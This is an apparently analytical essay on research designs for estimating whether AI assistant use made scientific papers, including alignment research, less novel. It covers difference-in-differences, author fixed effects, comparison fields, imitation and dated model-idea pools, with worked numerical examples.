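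Usage logs don't depend on memory. With a researcher's consent, a program could go through their old chats and count how often they asked for ideas before each project. Safari and Babaei (2026), in *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT*, also recommend recording how many alternatives people considered and which model outputs reached the final paper. Chats contain unpublished ideas, so the program should run on the researcher's own computer and share only the counts. Volunteers may not be typical, but even fifty could show how many apparent non-users had brainstormed with a model.

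### Comparing changes between groups

Difference-in-differences compares the change in a more exposed group with the change in a less exposed group:

effect = (H_after − H_before) − (L_after − L_before)

where H is the average outcome for heavy users and L the average for light users. Suppose that the outcome is a paper's average distance from its ten closest predecessors.

| | 2020–2022 | 2023–2025 | Change |
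|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 0.30 | 0.26 | −0.04 |
| Light users | 0.31 | 0.29 | −0.02 |

The estimate is −0.04 − (−0.02) = −0.02. Subtracting the light users' change removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as the growth of the field, which gives every new paper more potential neighbours.

The design assumes parallel trends, meaning that without AI both groups would have changed by the same amount. Nobody can observe this directly, but an analyst can check whether the groups moved together before 2023. If the heavy users' distance was already falling by an extra 0.005 a year, that alone would produce 0.015 of the 0.02 over the three years between the midpoints of the two periods. Parallel movement before 2023 supports the assumption but doesn't prove it, because a new funder could have started to favour one group in 2023.

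The estimate also isn't the total effect of AI. The share of the field's change that it explains depends on how much the light users used AI. If the two groups in the example are equally large, the field's average distance fell by 0.03.

- If light users never used AI, it lowered the heavy users' distance by 0.02 and had no effect on the rest. The average effect is 0.01, a third of the fall.
- If heavy users used AI for 80% of their papers and light users for 40%, a 40-point difference in use produced a 0.02 difference in distance. Each AI-assisted paper then lost 0.05, which gives a fall of 0.04 for heavy users and 0.02 for light users. AI explains the whole change.

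With the same −0.02, AI could therefore have caused a third of the narrowing or all of it. To report what share of a change is due to AI, a study has to estimate AI use in both groups, including use that leaves no markers.

### Information-systems journals after ChatGPT

Safari and Babaei used a design like this without measuring AI use at all. They analysed 13,847 articles from 2020 to 2025 in 44 leading journals on information systems, the study of how organisations use computing. They compared articles whose first author worked in an English-dominant country with articles whose first author worked elsewhere, on the reasoning that help with English might matter more to the second group. The outcome was the SPECTER2 distance between an article's title and abstract and its ten nearest neighbours from the previous two years. They fitted

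novelty = β₀ + β₁Post + β₂Group + β₃(Post × Group) + controls + error

where Post is 1 from 2023 onwards and Group is 1 for institutions outside English-dominant countries. The coefficient β₃ is the difference-in-differences estimate. It was −0.176 standard deviations, or about 7 percentile points, and hardly changed when they used 5, 15 or 20 neighbours.

This is decent evidence that the two groups moved relative to each other. The gap between them was almost the same in 2020, 2021 and 2022, and testing a false break at 2022 showed a change of only −0.021 (p = 0.709). Safari and Babaei caution that with so few early years, the test could easily miss a gradual divergence. They also didn't adjust their margins of error for articles that share an author or journal, so the p-values may be too small.

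Safari and Babaei rescaled novelty within each year to cancel the growth in the number of neighbours. This also cancels any rise or fall common to all articles, so the result doesn't show that the field narrowed. The second group started 0.201 standard deviations more novel than the first, and the shift removed most of that lead but didn't make the second group less novel than the first.

Polishing could explain much of this convergence. In 2022, words from Holzwarth and colleagues' marker list appeared in 79% of the biomedical papers they studied from countries without an English-speaking majority and 92% of those from English-speaking countries. By 2025, the figures were 95% and 96%. If unusual phrasing had made some information-systems abstracts look more distant from earlier ones, smoother English would bring them closer without any change in the research. Applying the rewriting test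 to each group's abstracts from 2020–2022 would check this.

The timing also fits poorly with ChatGPT as the explanation. When Safari and Babaei moved the break to 2024, the estimate shrank to −0.137. If the journals published equally many articles every year, the two estimates together imply a relative decline of about 0.17 in 2023 and 0.18 in the next two years. Almost the whole shift was therefore present in 2023, although authors had probably written many of that year's articles before ChatGPT existed. An effect of AI should have grown as more people used it. These implied figures are rough, but yearly estimates would settle the question.

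Another check is to calculate how much AI would have to reduce the novelty of each article that used it. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 37% of papers from English-speaking countries and 72% from other countries used AI in 2025. If use in information systems differed by the same 35 percentage points and AI caused the entire shift, each AI-assisted article would have to be about 0.5 standard deviations less novel (0.176/0.35). That would move a typical article from the 50th percentile of novelty to the 31st, which is possible but large.

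Safari and Babaei call the result a shift that differs between groups and don't attribute it to language models. The design would probably work less well for alignment. Liang and colleagues found that AI use in computer science preprints had reached similar levels in North America, China, continental Europe and the UK by 2024, so an institution's language would be a poor indicator of its researchers' exposure to AI.

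### Following the same authors

Author fixed effects compare each researcher with their own earlier or later work. The model is

Yᵢₜ = aᵢ + gₜ + βUᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

where Yᵢₜ is the outcome for author i in year t, aᵢ is a constant for that author, gₜ is a constant for the year and Uᵢₜ is the author's AI use. The constant aᵢ absorbs everything about a person that stays the same, such as training, first language or a taste for odd problems. If people with conventional interests are quicker to adopt chatbots, this won't bias β.

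Qian and colleagues linked AI use to less distinctive grants, using a constant for each investigator, field and year. Their estimates of AI use fell into two clusters, one near zero and one around 10 to 15% of sentences, which gave a clear contrast between low and higher use.

Fixed effects can't control for anything that changes along with AI use. An investigator might use a chatbot for a routine renewal close to the deadline and write a bold proposal without one. The renewal would have been less distinctive even without the chatbot.

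The method also needs people who published in both periods. Safari and Babaei had 1,079 such authors with 3,239 articles. Their estimate for this group was −0.142, close to the main result but no longer significant (p = 0.104). Alignment research has far fewer early papers, and the comparison would leave out the newcomers who wrote much of the later work. Including forum posts would help, as long as posts are compared only with posts.

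An author-level comparison can miss a change in how much each author publishes. Kusumegi and colleagues link the adoption of AI to 36.2% more preprints per author on arXiv. If half of a field's authors adopted AI and increased their output by that much, the adopters' share of the field's papers would rise from 50% to 58%. The field could narrow because AI users published more, even if every author kept writing the same kind of papers. Comparing a measurement that weights authors equally with one that weights papers equally would show how much this matters.

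### Comparison fields and countries

Another option is to compare alignment with a field that has similar funding but uses less AI. Mathematicians have used little AI so far, but their field's funding and hiring have little in common with alignment's. Biosecurity has some of the same donors, but biomedical researchers have adopted AI very quickly. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 19% of biomedical papers used it in 2023, 52% in 2024 and 77% in 2025. By now there may be no suitable field that uses little AI, so it is more realistic to compare fields by how early they adopted it.

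A comparison of alignment with other fields has only as many independent observations as there are fields, however many papers each field contains. A simple test is to treat each comparison field in turn as if it were alignment and count how often its change is at least as large as alignment's. With 19 comparison fields, alignment would need the largest change of all 20 to reach the usual 5% threshold. Language models also became the main subject of alignment research during this period, which didn't happen in any of the comparison fields, so even a clear difference could be due to that shift in subject rather than to AI use.

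Restrictions on access are a poor measure of AI use, although they have the advantage that researchers don't choose them. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, yet Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that AI was used in 82% of biomedical papers from China in 2025, compared with 28% of those from the UK. Chinese researchers can use domestic models or get around the block. Holzwarth and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, whose title states that scientists use ChatGPT more in countries that prohibit it.

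Italy had a cleaner interruption in April 2023, when OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks after an order from the national data protection authority. A block that short can reveal effects on tasks that take hours or days, such as writing code. But a research project takes months or years, and a researcher who wanted to ask a chatbot for ideas in April could ask in May. The block also came too early. Liang and colleagues find that signs of AI in papers began to rise sharply only about five months after ChatGPT's release, just as the block ended. Any effect on research agendas would be far too small to detect in later papers.

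A randomised trial would avoid these problems. A training programme for alignment researchers could give a random half of a cohort free access to a strong AI research assistant and compare how varied the two halves' project proposals were. The others could still buy access, so the trial would measure the effect of offering free access, not of using the assistant. The result would be more convincing than any of the comparisons above, but it would apply only to newcomers in their first months.

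### Crowded topics and imitation

Researchers on crowded topics may adopt AI sooner because they are racing competitors. Their papers would be more alike than other papers even if AI had no effect. Consistent with this, Liang and colleagues estimated that in September 2024 AI had modified 23.0% of sentences in computer science abstracts that closely resembled another abstract, and 18.7% in the rest.

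To test whether AI use made papers more similar or was just more common in crowded research areas, Liang and colleagues measured how far papers from 2023 were from papers published in 2022. Papers with high and low AI use were about equally far from their nearest neighbours in 2022, which suggests that they came from equally crowded areas. But within 2023, the high-use papers were closer to one another. Liang and colleagues see this as suggestive evidence that AI use increased similarity.

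Two other causes would produce the same result. A writing style that spread in 2023 would make AI-assisted papers more similar to one another but not to papers from 2022, so the similarity could be in wording alone. Some topics, such as tests of GPT-4, also became crowded only in 2023, and a measure based on 2022 would miss this. A study could exclude topics that barely existed before 2023 and repeat the check with coded methods instead of embeddings.

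Imitation can bias a difference-in-differences estimate because researchers who never use AI still read, cite and review the work of those who do. Suppose AI lowers users' distance from earlier work by 0.04, and imitation lowers non-users' distance by 0.02. Difference-in-differences would then attribute only 0.02 to AI, half of its effect on users. If non-users' distance also fell by 0.04, the estimate would be zero even though AI had caused all the narrowing. The estimate could instead be too large if non-users deliberately avoided ideas they associated with chatbots.

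An analyst can look for imitation by sorting non-users by how many of their co-authors and cited authors are heavy users. If non-users with many of these ties converged and those with few didn't, the simple estimate is probably too low. Researchers choose their collaborators partly by topic, so the analyst should make this comparison within topics.

### Testing papers against a dated pool of ideas

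None of these designs examines whether researchers took up the ideas that chatbots offered. A proposed test would collect ideas from a model of known date and check whether later papers became more similar to them.

1. Choose a model that researchers used at the time, with a known release date and a known end to its training data. Turn off web search.
2. Ask it several thousand times for alignment research projects, using realistic prompts that contain no terms coined later.
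3. Reduce the ideas and the field's papers to the same short forms as in the comparison of ideas, with entries such as problem and method.
4. Calculate what share of papers in each period match an idea in the pool.
5. Test whether matches became more common after the release than the earlier pattern predicts.

The main flaw in comparing a model's suggestions with later papers is that models also predict where a field was already going. Papers up to 2021 include the first work on many topics that grew afterwards, so the suggestions of a model trained on them would resemble papers from 2024 even if no researcher had used a chatbot.

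The months between the end of a model's training data and its release can help separate prediction from influence. For the first version of ChatGPT, the data mostly ended in September 2021 and the release came in November 2022. The model wasn't trained on papers written in between, and their authors couldn't have consulted it, so any matches come from prediction or chance. Suppose that 12% of papers match the pool at the start of this period and 10% a year later, as the field moves on. If the decline continued, 6% would match two years after the release. If 9% did, the extra 3 points could be due to the model's influence. But one year is a short period to project from, and the decline might have levelled off without the model.

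The test would be stronger if combined with a measure of exposure. If heavy users moved towards the pool after the release and light users on the same topics didn't, prediction alone would be a poor explanation. Ideas that only one company's model tends to suggest are especially informative, because they should spread mainly among that model's users. But a company's staff may have shaped its model's suggestions, so the test should exclude that company's employees.

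One could also build a second pool from open problems that researchers published before the release, to measure how well people predicted the field's direction. If later papers moved equally towards both pools, the model's suggestions may have been only what experts already expected.

The test also depends on access to old models, which companies retire. Models with public weights remain available, but alignment researchers may not have used them. Anyone who wants to run this test in a few years should save several thousand answers from each widely used model now, along with the exact prompts and dates.
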